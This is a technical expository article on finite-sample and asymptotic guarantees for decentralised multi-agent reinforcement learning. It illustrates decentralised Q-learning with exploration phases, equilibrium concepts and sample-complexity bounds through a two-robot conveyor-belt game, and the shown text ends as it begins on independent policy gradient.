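# Asymptotic and finite-sample guarantees for decentralised multi-agent learning

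## Decentralised learning and what a sample-complexity bound says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents into one environment, where each agent's reward and the next state depend on all the agents' actions. Researchers have applied it to traffic signals, power grids, teams of robots and games such as poker.

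While learning, a decentralised learner sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and exchanges no information with the other agents. Papers also call such learners independent, payoff-based or radically uncoupled. Some applications require learning of this kind. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) gives the example of autonomous vehicles from different companies, which cannot share information about their actions.

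Decentralised multi-agent learning is harder to analyse than single-agent learning because each agent's environment changes while the others learn, and the agent cannot observe why. Researchers have nonetheless proved for several algorithms that the agents settle into stable joint behaviour. Many of these guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that they hold only as the number of samples goes to infinity. An asymptotic guarantee does not bound an algorithm's sample complexity, which is the number of environment steps or episodes that suffices to reach a stated accuracy, so the agents might need a thousand steps or more steps than any computer could run.

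### A game with two agents and two actions

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s leads to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a. With one agent, the model becomes a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning.

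Suppose two robots tend a conveyor belt that is either running or stopped. At each step, each robot chooses action A or B. If both choose A, the belt runs at the next step with probability 0.9. If both choose B, the probability is 0.6, and if they choose differently, it is 0.1. These probabilities don't depend on whether the belt is running now. Each robot receives a reward of 1 for every step at which the belt runs, and 0 otherwise.

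A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The value V(s) of a joint policy is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, as in the conveyor game, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Theorists call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. Other papers use undiscounted episodes of H steps, where H has the same role.

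If the belt runs with a constant probability g at every step, the value is 9g from the stopped state and 9g + 1 from the running state. Two robots that always play A therefore have a value of 8.1 from the stopped state.

The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A decentralised learner can keep a Q-function only over its own actions. Robot 1's table has four entries, one for each combination of a state and one of its two actions.

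### Why the best action changes

Robot 1 never sees what robot 2 does. It sees only how often the belt runs after its own A or its own B, and those frequencies already contain robot 2's behaviour. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of all agents other than agent i, and a₋ᵢ for their actions. The others choose a₋ᵢ with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), and given that choice the next state follows P. Summing over the actions that agent i cannot see gives the transition probabilities it experiences:

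P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), with the sum over all a₋ᵢ.

Agent i's expected rewards average over the others' actions in the same way. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call the result agent i's induced Markov decision process. While the other agents hold their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so single-agent methods work.

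Let q be the probability that robot 2 plays A. If robot 1 plays A, the belt runs with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. If robot 1 plays B, the probability is 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.5q. The two probabilities are equal at q = 5/13, or about 0.38.

| Robot 2 plays A with probability | Belt runs after robot 1's A | Belt runs after robot 1's B | Robot 1's best action | Value of that action from the stopped state |
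|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.20 | A | 6.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | B | 4.50 |

Suppose robot 1 has correctly learned to play A, and robot 2's learning then moves q from 0.8 to 0.2. Robot 1's value falls from 6.66 to 2.34 even though it still plays A, and its best action is now B. This is an example of non-stationarity, in which the rewards and transitions one agent experiences change over time because the other agents are learning.

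Non-stationarity also makes old data misleading. Off-policy methods, of which Q-learning is the best known, can learn from transitions that any policy generated, so they usually store and reuse past experience. On-policy methods use only data that the current policies generated and discard it after each update. Old transitions stay valid for a single agent because P never changes, but they do not stay valid for robot 1. Suppose half the stored transitions date from q = 0.8 and half from q = 0.2, with A and B equally common in each half. The pooled frequencies are 0.50 after A and 0.35 after B, so robot 1 picks A, which is the wrong choice against robot 2's current policy. On-policy learning avoids this mistake but needs fresh samples after every update.

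### Equilibrium, and how far the agents are from it

With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of independently executed policies, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its own value by changing its policy alone. The conveyor game has several. In one, both robots always play A and the value is 8.1. A robot that switched alone would cut the belt's chance of running from 0.9 to 0.1. In another, both always play B and the value is 5.4. In a third, each robot plays A with probability 5/13 and the value is about 3.7. So even when the agents have identical rewards, they may converge to a poor Nash equilibrium.

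The Nash gap, also called the duality gap or exploitability, is the amount agents could gain by changing their own policy alone. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If robot 1 always plays A and robot 2 plays A with probability 0.2, each has a value of 2.34 from the stopped state. Robot 1 could reach 4.50 by switching to B, a gain of 2.16, and robot 2 could reach 8.10 by always playing A, a gain of 5.76. Some papers report the largest gain, here 5.76, and others the sum, here 7.92. The two can differ by a factor as large as the number of agents, which matters when comparing bounds. An accuracy of ε usually means a gap of at most ε.

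Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general for general-sum games, where the agents' rewards can differ in arbitrary ways. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) therefore study weaker targets. The most common is the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a distribution over joint policies from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a different policy. If both robots see the same coin toss and always play A on heads and B on tails, the expected value is 6.75. Neither robot can gain by deviating, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If each robot tosses its own coin instead, they mismatch half the time and the value drops to about 3.8. A CCE thus allows correlation that independent agents cannot produce without shared randomness. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but some CCEs are not Nash equilibria.

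A guarantee also has to specify which policy is near equilibrium. One option is the last iterate, the policy being played at the current step. In a version of the conveyor game where robot 2 earns a reward when the belt is stopped, robot 1 gains by matching robot 2's action and robot 2 gains by mismatching. If they take turns switching to their best reply, play cycles from (A, A) to (A, B), (B, B), (B, A) and back to (A, A), so the last iterate never settles.

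An average over the history of play can behave better. Yorulmaz and colleagues recall the classical result for games with a single state: if every agent's regret per round tends to zero, the average of play tends to a CCE. An agent's regret is its shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. To use such a guarantee, one draws a past joint policy at random and plays it. Chen and colleagues show how to convert a regret bound into a sample-complexity bound for one agent with S states, A actions and episodes of length H. If regret over K episodes is at most about √(SAH³K), a policy drawn at random from the K falls short of the optimum by about √(SAH³/K), so roughly SAH³/ε² episodes suffice for accuracy ε. With several agents, each has to draw the same index, so they again need a shared coin. A last-iterate guarantee needs no common draw and no archive of old policies, but is usually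 harder to prove.

### What the agents know while they learn

Papers differ widely in what they assume an agent knows, and a sample count means little without that assumption. The table runs from the most information available to the agent to the least.

| Arrangement | What is available during learning | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | Every agent's actions and rewards | Centralised training, after which each agent acts on local information |
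| Communication | Messages from some or all other agents | Agents that share estimates with neighbours in a network |
| Observed actions | The joint action after each step, though not the others' policies | "Joint action learners" |
| Implicit coordination | Own data only, with an agreement built into the algorithm | Common update times, unequal step sizes, a shared random seed |
| Decentralised | State, own actions, own rewards | "Local action learners" |

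*Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a range of settings, from one where a controller has full access to the game and coordinates the agents to one where an agent may not know that other agents exist.

An agent that observes the joint action can need fewer samples than one that does not. A robot that records its partner's actions can estimate q by counting. Its old data also stay useful, because when policies change, only the weights change and P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) stays the same. But the agent has to keep statistics for every joint action, and the number of joint actions multiplies with each additional agent.

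Implicit coordination is easy to mistake for full decentralisation because the agents observe the same things in both cases. In *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) point out that several algorithms with strong guarantees rely on agents agreeing when they may revise their policies and keeping them fixed in between. The agents exchange no messages during learning, but the common schedule has to be set beforehand. They consider this reasonable in some settings but restrictive where agents choose their parameters separately. Yorulmaz and colleagues define decentralisation more strictly, ruling out shared random bits as well as messages and revealed policies. An abstract that uses the word "decentralised" may mean either, which matters when comparing results because an algorithm's good rate may be partly due to coordination.

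### Convergence, a finite bound, a polynomial bound

An asymptotic guarantee, a finite bound and a bound polynomial in the size of the game are different claims, and a very small example separates them. Take one agent, one state and one action, with a reward that is always 0. The correct Q-value is 0. Start the estimate at Q = 1. At each update Q-learning moves the estimate a fraction λ of the way towards its target, which is the reward plus γ times the current estimate, so

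Q ← (1 − λ)Q + λγQ = (1 − (1 − γ)λ)Q.

With the textbook step size λ = 1/k at the k-th update, the error after k updates is the product of the factors 1 − (1 − γ)/j for j from 1 to k, which is close to 1/k^(1−γ). The error tends to zero, so the algorithm converges, but reducing it to 0.1 takes roughly 10^(1/(1−γ)) updates, even though the example has no noise and only one agent. That is around ten billion updates for γ = 0.9 and around 10^100 for γ = 0.99. At a billion updates a second, 10^100 updates would take about 10^91 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

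If the step size is instead λ = 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), successive factors cancel and the error after k updates is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k). Reaching an error of 0.1 takes 90 updates for γ = 0.9 and 900 for γ = 0.99. Both step sizes satisfy the standard conditions for convergence, so an asymptotic theorem gives the same guarantee for both.

The slow case also occurs outside the toy example. Wainwright (2019), in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, uses the same product to explain why the 1/k step leads to bounds exponential in 1/(1 − γ). Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, had already proved that this exponential dependence is unavoidable with the 1/k step, and that step sizes 1/k^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, give a polynomial dependence. According to *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020), when there is noise, the mean squared error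 under the 1/k step can fall no faster than 1/n^(2(1−γ)) after n updates, whereas a well-chosen step size achieves 1/n.

The 1/k learner has an asymptotic guarantee and a finite bound of 10^(1/(1−γ)) updates for an error of 0.1. It lacks a polynomial bound, one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of states and actions, the horizon, 1/ε and, in a game, the number of agents. Quasi-polynomial counts such as n^(log n) lie between polynomial and exponential. At n = 1,000, n² is a million, n^(log n) is about 10^21 and 2^n is about 10^301. A quasi-polynomial bound may therefore be a theoretical advance and still be useless for planning an experiment.

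Chen and colleagues analyse a learner with a simulator that can sample any state and joint action. It needs about SH⁴ · A₁A₂⋯A_m / ε² samples to find an approximate Nash equilibrium or CCE among m agents, where agent i has A_i actions. This count is polynomial in the size of the game if size is measured by the number of joint actions, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and thirty have more than a billion. A decentralised learner's table has only S · A_i entries however many agents there are, but this doesn't prove that the learner needs correspondingly few samples.

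### The yardstick: one learner in a world that stands still

A natural baseline for any of these counts is a single agent running Q-learning in a fixed environment. The agent follows one long trajectory, chooses actions by some fixed exploratory policy, and after each step updates only the entry it has just visited:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over a′.

Li and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, analysed this setting, and Chen and colleagues, writing in November 2026, present the resulting bound as the state of the art. With a suitable constant step size η, every entry of the table is within ε of its correct value, with high probability, after a number of steps of order

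1/(μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ)),

apart from constants and logarithms. A lower bound for Q-learning matches the part that contains ε, so a cleverer analysis of the same algorithm cannot improve it.

The accuracy enters as 1/ε², the ordinary price of averaging noisy samples: half the error costs four times the data.

The sample count grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. Two of the four powers come from scale, since values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) and a fixed ε becomes a finer relative accuracy as the horizon grows. One power comes from Q-learning itself. Wainwright notes that the best possible dependence for any method is the third power, which a learner attains by first estimating the transition probabilities and then planning with them. Wainwright's worst-case bound for Q-learning had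 the fifth power, but simulations suggested the fourth, which a later proof confirmed. A modified Q-learning that reduces the variance of its updates reaches the third power for ε up to 1.

Coverage, or how often the agent visits every state and action, enters the bound through μ_min, the long-run share of time the trajectory spends on its least-visited state-action pair. The agent learns about that pair only when it visits it, so the rarest pair limits how quickly the agent learns. Suppose robot 2 holds q = 0.8 and robot 1 chooses A and B equally often. The belt then runs 47 per cent of the time, and the rarest pair's share is 0.235. If robot 1 plays B only one time in a hundred, that share falls to about 0.0027, and the first term of the bound grows almost ninetyfold.

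The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the state barely depends on where the trajectory started. For the equal-choice robot it is 2, because the belt's next state depends only on the latest actions. The mixing time appears only in the second term, which does not depend on ε, so it adds a fixed number of start-up steps. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first term is about 4.3 million steps and the second about 85. These are worst-case orders of magnitude with the constants left out, so they are mainly useful for comparing the two terms. A game this simple would probably need far fewer steps.

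The formula's shape comes from the proof, which divides the trajectory into windows of length about t_mix/μ_min. In each window, with high probability, the agent visits every pair at least on the order of t_mix times. A window therefore makes at least as much progress as that many rounds of an idealised Q-learning that updates every entry at once, and this idealised version needs about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) rounds. An earlier analysis, *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020), uses the same two quantities. It also gives a version that does not need the trajectory to mix and is based on the cover time, the time the trajectory takes to visit every pair at least once.

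The bound applies to a robot in the conveyor game only while its partner's q stays fixed. When q changes, the correct Q-values change too, so the robot's estimates have no fixed target to converge to. Both μ_min and t_mix also depend on the partner's policy, and in a larger game another agent can make whole parts of the state space nearly unreachable. A finite-sample proof for decentralised learners therefore has to control how fast the target moves and ensure coverage that each agent only partly controls. An asymptotic proof can often avoid both problems by letting some quantity go to infinity or zero.

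### The position in January 2024

In their January 2024 survey, Jiang and colleagues called research on fully decentralised learning preliminary and listed sample complexity among its open questions. Most of the convergence results they covered were asymptotic, both for agents that share one reward and for agents with their own rewards. Some of the algorithms were also on-policy, which they expected to lead to poor sample efficiency, especially with many agents. The clearest of the exceptions to the asymptotic results was V-learning, which has an explicit polynomial bound on the number of samples needed to reach a CCE.

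Their survey was a fair summary of the field, but it missed at least one finite-sample bound that was already available. It describes the guarantee for decentralised Q-learning, an algorithm by Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel, as asymptotic, and does not cite Gao and colleagues, who had derived a sample-complexity bound for that algorithm in 2021. Gao and colleagues started from the existing convergence proof and reported that many of the steps needed to extend it to a finite number of samples were nontrivial.

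## Decentralised Q-learning with policies held fixed in phases

In independent Q-learning, the simplest decentralised method, every agent runs single-agent Q-learning and ignores the others. It needs no communication and only a small table, but the agents' policies may never converge. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) changes the method so that it converges in a large class of games, but the proof gives no convergence rate. Comparing that proof with the finite-sample bound of Gao and colleagues shows which steps a finite-sample proof has to replace and what the replacements require.

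### How independent Q-learning can fail to settle

Consider a repeated game, which has a single state, and agents that care only about the immediate reward. Q-learning then reduces to a running average of the rewards that followed each action:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η[r − Q(a)].

Each agent usually plays the action with the highest average and occasionally tries another. Suppose robot 1 in the conveyor game favours A while robot 2 favours B. The belt then rarely runs. When either robot tries its other action, the two match and the belt runs far more often, so both learn to prefer their other action. If they switch at about the same time, they mismatch again, because each has adapted correctly to the action its partner has just stopped favouring. Robot 1 now favours B and robot 2 favours A, and the process can repeat.

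Random differences in timing will usually break this cycle, so the example illustrates a mechanism and does not prove failure. David Leslie and Edmund Collins had connected the averaging rule for two agents to fictitious play, an older procedure in which each agent responds to the frequencies of its opponent's past actions. They proved convergence in two-agent zero-sum games and in partnership games, where both agents receive the same reward, so two robots with one state and one shared reward would settle. They also found persistent oscillation in a game that Shapley devised. Arslan and Yüksel state that independent Q-learning can oscillate even in repeated coordination games, but their support is indirect, because it is a result that fictitious play fails to converge in some of those games. Convergence with more than two agents was an open question even in repeated games, and there were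 no analytical results for games with several states.

### Exploration phases

Arslan and Yüksel's remedy is to stop the environment from changing while the agents learn. They divide time into exploration phases, long blocks of steps during which no agent changes its policy. The idea comes from regret testing, which Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young developed for games with a single state. Each agent has a baseline policy, which assigns one action to each state, and does the following in every phase:

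1. At each step it plays its baseline action with probability 1 − ρ and a uniformly random action with probability ρ.
2. It updates its Q-table by ordinary Q-learning from its own rewards.
3. At the end of the phase it lists all the policies that are optimal, within a small tolerance, according to its Q-table.
4. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps that policy. If not, it still keeps the policy with probability λ, called the inertia, and otherwise switches to a random policy from the list.
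5. It resets its Q-table and begins the next phase.

Within a phase the other agents' policies are fixed, so single-agent theory applies. Given enough steps, each agent learns its best replies, meaning the policies with the highest value against the others' current policies.

The exploration rate ρ and the tolerance must suit the game. Each agent learns to respond to partners that act randomly at rate ρ instead of to their baseline policies, so ρ must be small enough that this difference does not change which actions look best. The tolerance allows for the remaining estimation error, but it must be smaller than the minimum Q-value separation. This is the smallest nonzero difference between the correct Q-values of two actions in the same state, over all agents, states and deterministic policies of the other agents. With a larger tolerance, an agent could accept a policy that is not a best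 reply.

### Weakly acyclic games

Even with perfect learning, a sequence of best replies may never end. In the version of the conveyor game where robot 2 wants the belt to stop, best replies cycle through the same joint policies forever. Arslan and Yüksel therefore restrict the class of games.

Weak acyclicity is defined on a graph whose nodes are the deterministic joint policies. An arrow runs from one joint policy to another if a single agent can make that change by switching to a strict best reply, which is a best reply that raises its value from at least one state. A joint policy with no outgoing arrows is an equilibrium. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint policy, some path of arrows leads to an equilibrium. The graph may contain cycles, as long as a path leads out of each one. Games in which all agents share one reward are weakly acyclic, as are potential games, in which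 a single function of the joint policy improves whenever one agent improves its own value by switching alone. Games without a deterministic equilibrium, such as the one with the stopped belt, are not weakly acyclic.

The ordinary conveyor game is weakly acyclic, and it shows why the algorithm needs inertia. Each robot chooses one of two actions in each of two states, so it has four deterministic policies. Its only best reply is to copy the other robot's policy, because matching always makes the belt more likely to run. Four of the 16 joint policies are therefore equilibria, and from any of the other twelve, the robots reach an equilibrium if exactly one of them switches to its best reply. If both switch at once, they exchange policies, and without inertia they would do so after every phase. With λ = 0.5, exactly one robot switches with probability one half, so they need two phases on average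 to reach an equilibrium.

A second algorithm in the same paper covers a strictly larger class of games. Each agent evaluates its baseline policy and one randomly drawn alternative, and may switch to the alternative if it is better, even if it is not the best. This requires each agent to keep a second Q-table.

### Why the limit proof gives no rate

The proof starts from an idealised process in which every agent computes its best replies exactly at the end of each phase. Let L be a number of single-agent switches that suffices to reach an equilibrium from any joint policy. Because of inertia, there is always some chance that, for L phases in a row, the right agent makes the right switch while the others keep their policies. So from any joint policy, the agents are at an equilibrium L phases later with probability at least p, for some p > 0. No agent has a reason to switch once they are at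 an equilibrium, so the probability that they have not reached one after n blocks of L phases is at most (1 − p)^n, which tends to zero as n grows.

The agents replace the exact calculations with learned Q-tables. Because single-agent Q-learning converges, a long enough finite phase makes all the tables accurate enough with probability close to 1. Each agent's list then contains exactly its true best replies, and the real process follows the idealised one. If every phase is long enough, the joint policy is an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every sufficiently late phase. If the phase lengths grow fast enough, the agents settle on one equilibrium with probability 1.

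Neither half of the argument gives a sample count. The proof uses a limit to show that a suitable phase length exists but gives no formula for it, although Arslan and Yüksel remark that known rates for single-agent Q-learning could supply one. The larger gap is p, which the proof shows only to be positive. The theorem holds whether p is 0.5, in which case a few blocks suffice, or 10^−30, in which case no experiment would ever finish.

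Their simulation shows that short phases can be enough in a small game, a prisoner's dilemma with two agents, two actions and two states. The state indicates, with 30 per cent error, whether both agents cooperated at the previous step. Always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is cooperating only when the state indicates cooperation. They ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 starting policies and compared the result with the idealised process.

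| Steps per phase | Share of updates at an equilibrium | Share of updates in agreement with the idealised process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

Agreement improved much more slowly than the share at an equilibrium, presumably because the two processes often settled on different equilibria. The simulated agents used a tolerance of zero and carried their Q-tables over between phases, so they did not exactly meet the theorem's conditions.

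### How many phases

Gao and colleagues replaced "p is above zero" with a formula. For N agents with the same inertia λ, each with |Π| deterministic policies,

p ≥ ((1 − λ)λ^(N−1) / |Π|)^L.

The expression in the outer brackets is a lower bound on the chance that one particular agent switches to one particular policy while the other N − 1 agents keep theirs. The number of policies matters because an agent picks at random among its best replies, and in the worst case nearly all its policies are best replies but only one leads towards an equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel described p as depending only on the inertias and L, omitting the number of policies. The idealised process needs at most about L·ln(1/δ)/p phases to be at an equilibrium with probability 1 − δ.

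The number of phases given by the formula grows quickly with the number of states S, because |Π| = A^S, where A is the number of actions. Take two agents with two actions each, λ = 0.5, L = 2 and a failure probability of 5 per cent. With three states, |Π| is 8, p is at least 1/1,024, and the formula gives about 6,100 phases. With ten states, |Π| is 1,024, the lower bound on p falls to about 6 × 10^−8, and the number of phases rises to about 10^8. These phase counts are bounds for an idealised process with exact best replies, not measured times, and they exclude the steps inside each phase.

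The formula can be loose, as it is in the conveyor game. With L = 1 and four policies per robot, it gives p ≥ 1/16 and 48 phases for a failure probability of 5 per cent. The true value of p is 1/2, so five phases suffice. The formula is loose here because it allows for a choice among four policies when each robot has only one best reply, and because it does not account for the possibility that either robot may be the one to switch.

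Learning errors further increase the number of phases needed for the guarantee. Let δ′ be the probability that some agent's Q-table is too inaccurate at some point during a block of L phases. Such an error can move the agents out of an equilibrium, and they may then need about 1/p blocks to return. The proof therefore guarantees an equilibrium in the long run with probability of only about p/(p + δ′). For an overall failure probability of 5 per cent, δ′ has to be about p/19, or 5 × 10^−5 in the three-state example. Gao and colleagues' theorem then requires about 3.6 × 10^7 phases with three states and about 10^16 with ten, because the required number grows as 1/p².

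Most of that increase is slack in the last step of the proof. If x_n is the probability of being at an equilibrium after n blocks, the proof establishes that

x_(n+1) ≥ (1 − δ′)[x_n + p(1 − x_n)].

It then assumes that each block makes only the smallest improvement this inequality allows. Solving the inequality directly shows that x_n approaches its limit geometrically. With δ′ = p/40, about 7,300 phases are enough for three states and about 1.2 × 10^8 for ten, close to the idealised counts. The smaller δ′ lengthens each phase only slightly, since the phase length depends on it logarithmically. The number of phases still grows exponentially with the number of states because of p.

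### How long each phase has to be

Gao and colleagues set the length of a phase using a version of the single-agent bound from the previous section with the fifth power of the effective horizon. Here μ_min is the share of the rarest state-action pair across all the agents. The main term is 1/(μ_min (1 − γ)⁵ ε²), and the second term again contains the mixing time t_mix.

Whereas the user chooses ε in the single-agent problem, here it depends on the game, because the agents have to rank their actions correctly. An agent at an equilibrium must not leave it by mistake, and an agent whose policy is not a best reply must detect this, or the process stalls. Gao and colleagues mention ensuring this detection as one of the nontrivial steps in the finite-sample proof. They set ε to the smaller of 1/(2(1 − γ)) and one sixteenth of the minimum Q-value separation. The agents then reach an exact equilibrium,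 but one near-tie between two actions lengthens every phase, even if it arises only against a policy that the other agents never use. Halving the separation at least quadruples the main term.

The exploration rate has to be low, so that the agents learn about each other's baseline policies, but then they rarely try their other actions. In the conveyor game with γ = 0.9, the separation is about 0.35, which makes ε about 0.022. The theorem's formula then gives an exploration rate of ρ ≈ 0.0045, so each robot departs from its baseline action about once in 450 steps. The rarest state-action pair occurs in about 0.02 per cent of steps, and the main term comes to about 9 × 10^11 steps per phase. Phases of 1,000 steps were enough in Arslan and Yüksel's simulated game, which has the same numbers of agents, states and actions.

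Neither μ_min nor t_mix is part of a game's description, so Gao and colleagues also bound them. They assume that for any two states, some sequence of H joint actions leads from one to the other with probability at least κ, and that the states do not recur in a fixed cycle. In the worst case only one sequence works, and every agent plays its part in it only through random exploration. That gives

μ_min ≥ κ(ρ/A)^(NH+1).

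The phase length therefore contains the factor (A/ρ)^(NH+1), which is exponential in the number of agents multiplied by H. With two actions, ρ = 0.1 and H = 4, the factor is about 5 × 10^11 for two agents and 8 × 10^16 for three. The number of samples needed for the guarantee therefore grows rapidly with the number of agents, even though each agent's table stays small. The mixing-time term is worse because it contains almost the square of this factor. Both bounds leave out every other route to a state, so they may be far too pessimistic in a game with many routes.

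The theorem also requires the exploration rate and the tolerance to be set as functions of the minimum Q-value separation, which depends on how each agent's rewards respond to the other agents' policies. An agent cannot compute this separation from its own data before learning starts, so a designer who knows the game would have to supply both settings.

### The grid-world experiment

Gao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 3 × 3 grid where one agent moves a marker vertically and the other moves it horizontally. Both lose 1 per step until the marker reaches a corner cell, where it stays. Each agent has 1,728 deterministic policies, so there are about three million joint policies. The agents explored at ρ = 0.4 with inertia 0.3. In 50 runs with phases of 200 steps, the share of phases at an equilibrium rose with the number of phases, and every run of 20 or more phases visited an equilibrium.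 The formula for p would require about 25,000 phases, even if one switch always sufficed to reach an equilibrium.

The positive shares show only that each run was at an equilibrium at least once, so they do not establish the paper's conclusion that the joint policy converged from every starting point. Some of the equilibria are also very poor. For example, if one agent always moves down and the other always moves right, both away from the goal, neither can do better by changing its own policy alone. The game also does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because no sequence of actions leads out of the corner cell. The experiment is evidence that short phases can work, but it does not test the bound.

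The same paper extends the analysis to agents that estimate Q-values as a weighted sum of d features instead of storing a table. The target becomes a linear approximated equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best reply according to the closest linear fit to its Q-values. This need not be a Nash equilibrium. The theorem also requires the approximation error to be less than (1 − γ)/8 of the separation between the fitted values, which is strict when γ is near 1. The experiment for this version used 18 features for 21 state-action pairs, so it provides little evidence about games too large for a table.

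### Agents without a common clock

The phases are a form of implicit coordination, because all the agents have to revise their policies at the same times. If robot 2 revises its policy halfway through robot 1's phase, robot 1's Q-table mixes data from two different policies of robot 2.

Yongacoglu and colleagues dropped the common schedule and made the step size constant, but otherwise kept most of the algorithm. Arslan and Yüksel's agents reduce their step size with every visit to a state-action pair during a phase, which gives old data a lasting influence. With the step size 1/n, an agent that has visited a pair 1,000 times before its partner switches policy needs about 63,000 further visits to reduce the weight of the old data to about 1.6 per cent. With a constant step size of 0.08, it needs 50. However, a constant step size never lets the estimates stop fluctuating, so it has to be small,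 and the smaller it is, the more slowly the agent forgets old data.

Each agent now chooses its own phase lengths, provided they all lie between T and R·T steps for some common T and R. The proof groups the agents' update times into active periods, separated by at least T/N steps in which no agent updates its policy, and shows that no agent has more than R + 1 chances to switch in one period. Because of inertia, there is a positive probability that every agent keeps its policy except the one whose switch leads towards an equilibrium. The agents no longer need a common clock, but their phase lengths must still be on a common scale, because T has to be long relative to R and to all the agents' step sizes.

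No rate survived the change. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε "for all sufficiently large" times, without saying how large. The proof does contain an explicit lower bound for its counterpart of p. For agents with equal inertia and equally many policies it is

(min{(1 − λ)/|Π|, λ})^(N(R+1)(L+1)).

Their simulation converged much faster than this expression suggests. The game has two agents, two states and two actions, and a single switch always leads to an equilibrium. With λ = 0.2 and R = 3, the bound is about 7 × 10^−12. Yet with phase lengths drawn at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, the share of 500 runs at an equilibrium rose from 26 per cent at the start to 62 per cent after 10,000 steps and 98.4 per cent after 40,000. By then each agent had completed at most eight phases. A sample count could probably be derived from the proof, which relies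 on an existing finite-time error bound for Q-learning with a constant step size, but with p this small it would have no practical use.

### Searching for the best equilibrium

All these algorithms stop at the first equilibrium they reach. The four deterministic equilibria of the conveyor game have values of 8.1, 7.4, 6.4 and 5.4 from the stopped state. If both robots start with random policies and have equal inertia, one ends up copying the other, and they reach each equilibrium, including the best, with probability 1/4.

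Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, changed what agents do at the end of each phase in games where all agents prefer the same joint policies. Each agent sums its Q-values for its own baseline policy over all states and compares this score with its best score from a window of recent phases. If the current score is nearly as good, the agent behaves as before, except that it jumps to a random policy with a tiny probability u. If the score is worse, it jumps with a much larger probability v. The agents therefore leave poor equilibria quickly and good ones rarely. The researchers describe this as the first guarantee that learners who see only their own actions reach the best joint policy in games with several states.

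The guarantee is a limit, and the authors' analysis of an idealised version, in which agents know whether the joint policy is optimal, shows why a useful rate would be hard to get. The long-run share of phases that the agents spend at an optimal policy is at least

1 − Σu / (Σu + Π_i(v/|Π_i|)),

where Σu adds the small probabilities over the agents and the product runs over agents i, each with |Π_i| policies. The product is the chance that all the agents jump to the right policies in the same phase. For two agents with two actions, three states and v = 0.5, it is 1/256, and a 95 per cent share requires u to be about 10^−4. With ten states the product is about one in 4.2 million and u has to be about 6 × 10^−9. In the worst case the agents are guessing the optimal joint policy at random, and every additional agent multiplies the number of possibilities by |Π|.

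A variant replaces the moving comparison with a fixed threshold and converges with probability 1. The threshold must separate the optimal policies from all others. In the conveyor game, this means it must correspond to a value between 7.4 and 8.1 from the stopped state. Choosing the threshold therefore requires knowing roughly how good the best policy is before learning begins.

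## Independent policy gradient in zero-sum and potential games

The agents in the previous section switch between deterministic policies, and their sample bounds grow exponentially with the number of states because the number of policies does. Policy gradient methods avoid this by having each agent keep a randomised policy and, after each batch of experience, shift a little probability towards the actions that earned more. When every agent does this using only its own data, the method is called independent policy gradient. It has polynomial bounds for reaching an approximate Nash equilibrium in zero-sum and potential Markov games, although some of the polynomials are very large.

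### Estimating a gradient from one trajectory

The simplest version uses the probabilities π_i(a | s) as the agent's parameters. The gradient then has one entry for each state and each of the agent's own actions, which gives the rate at which the agent's value would rise if it put more weight on that action in that state.

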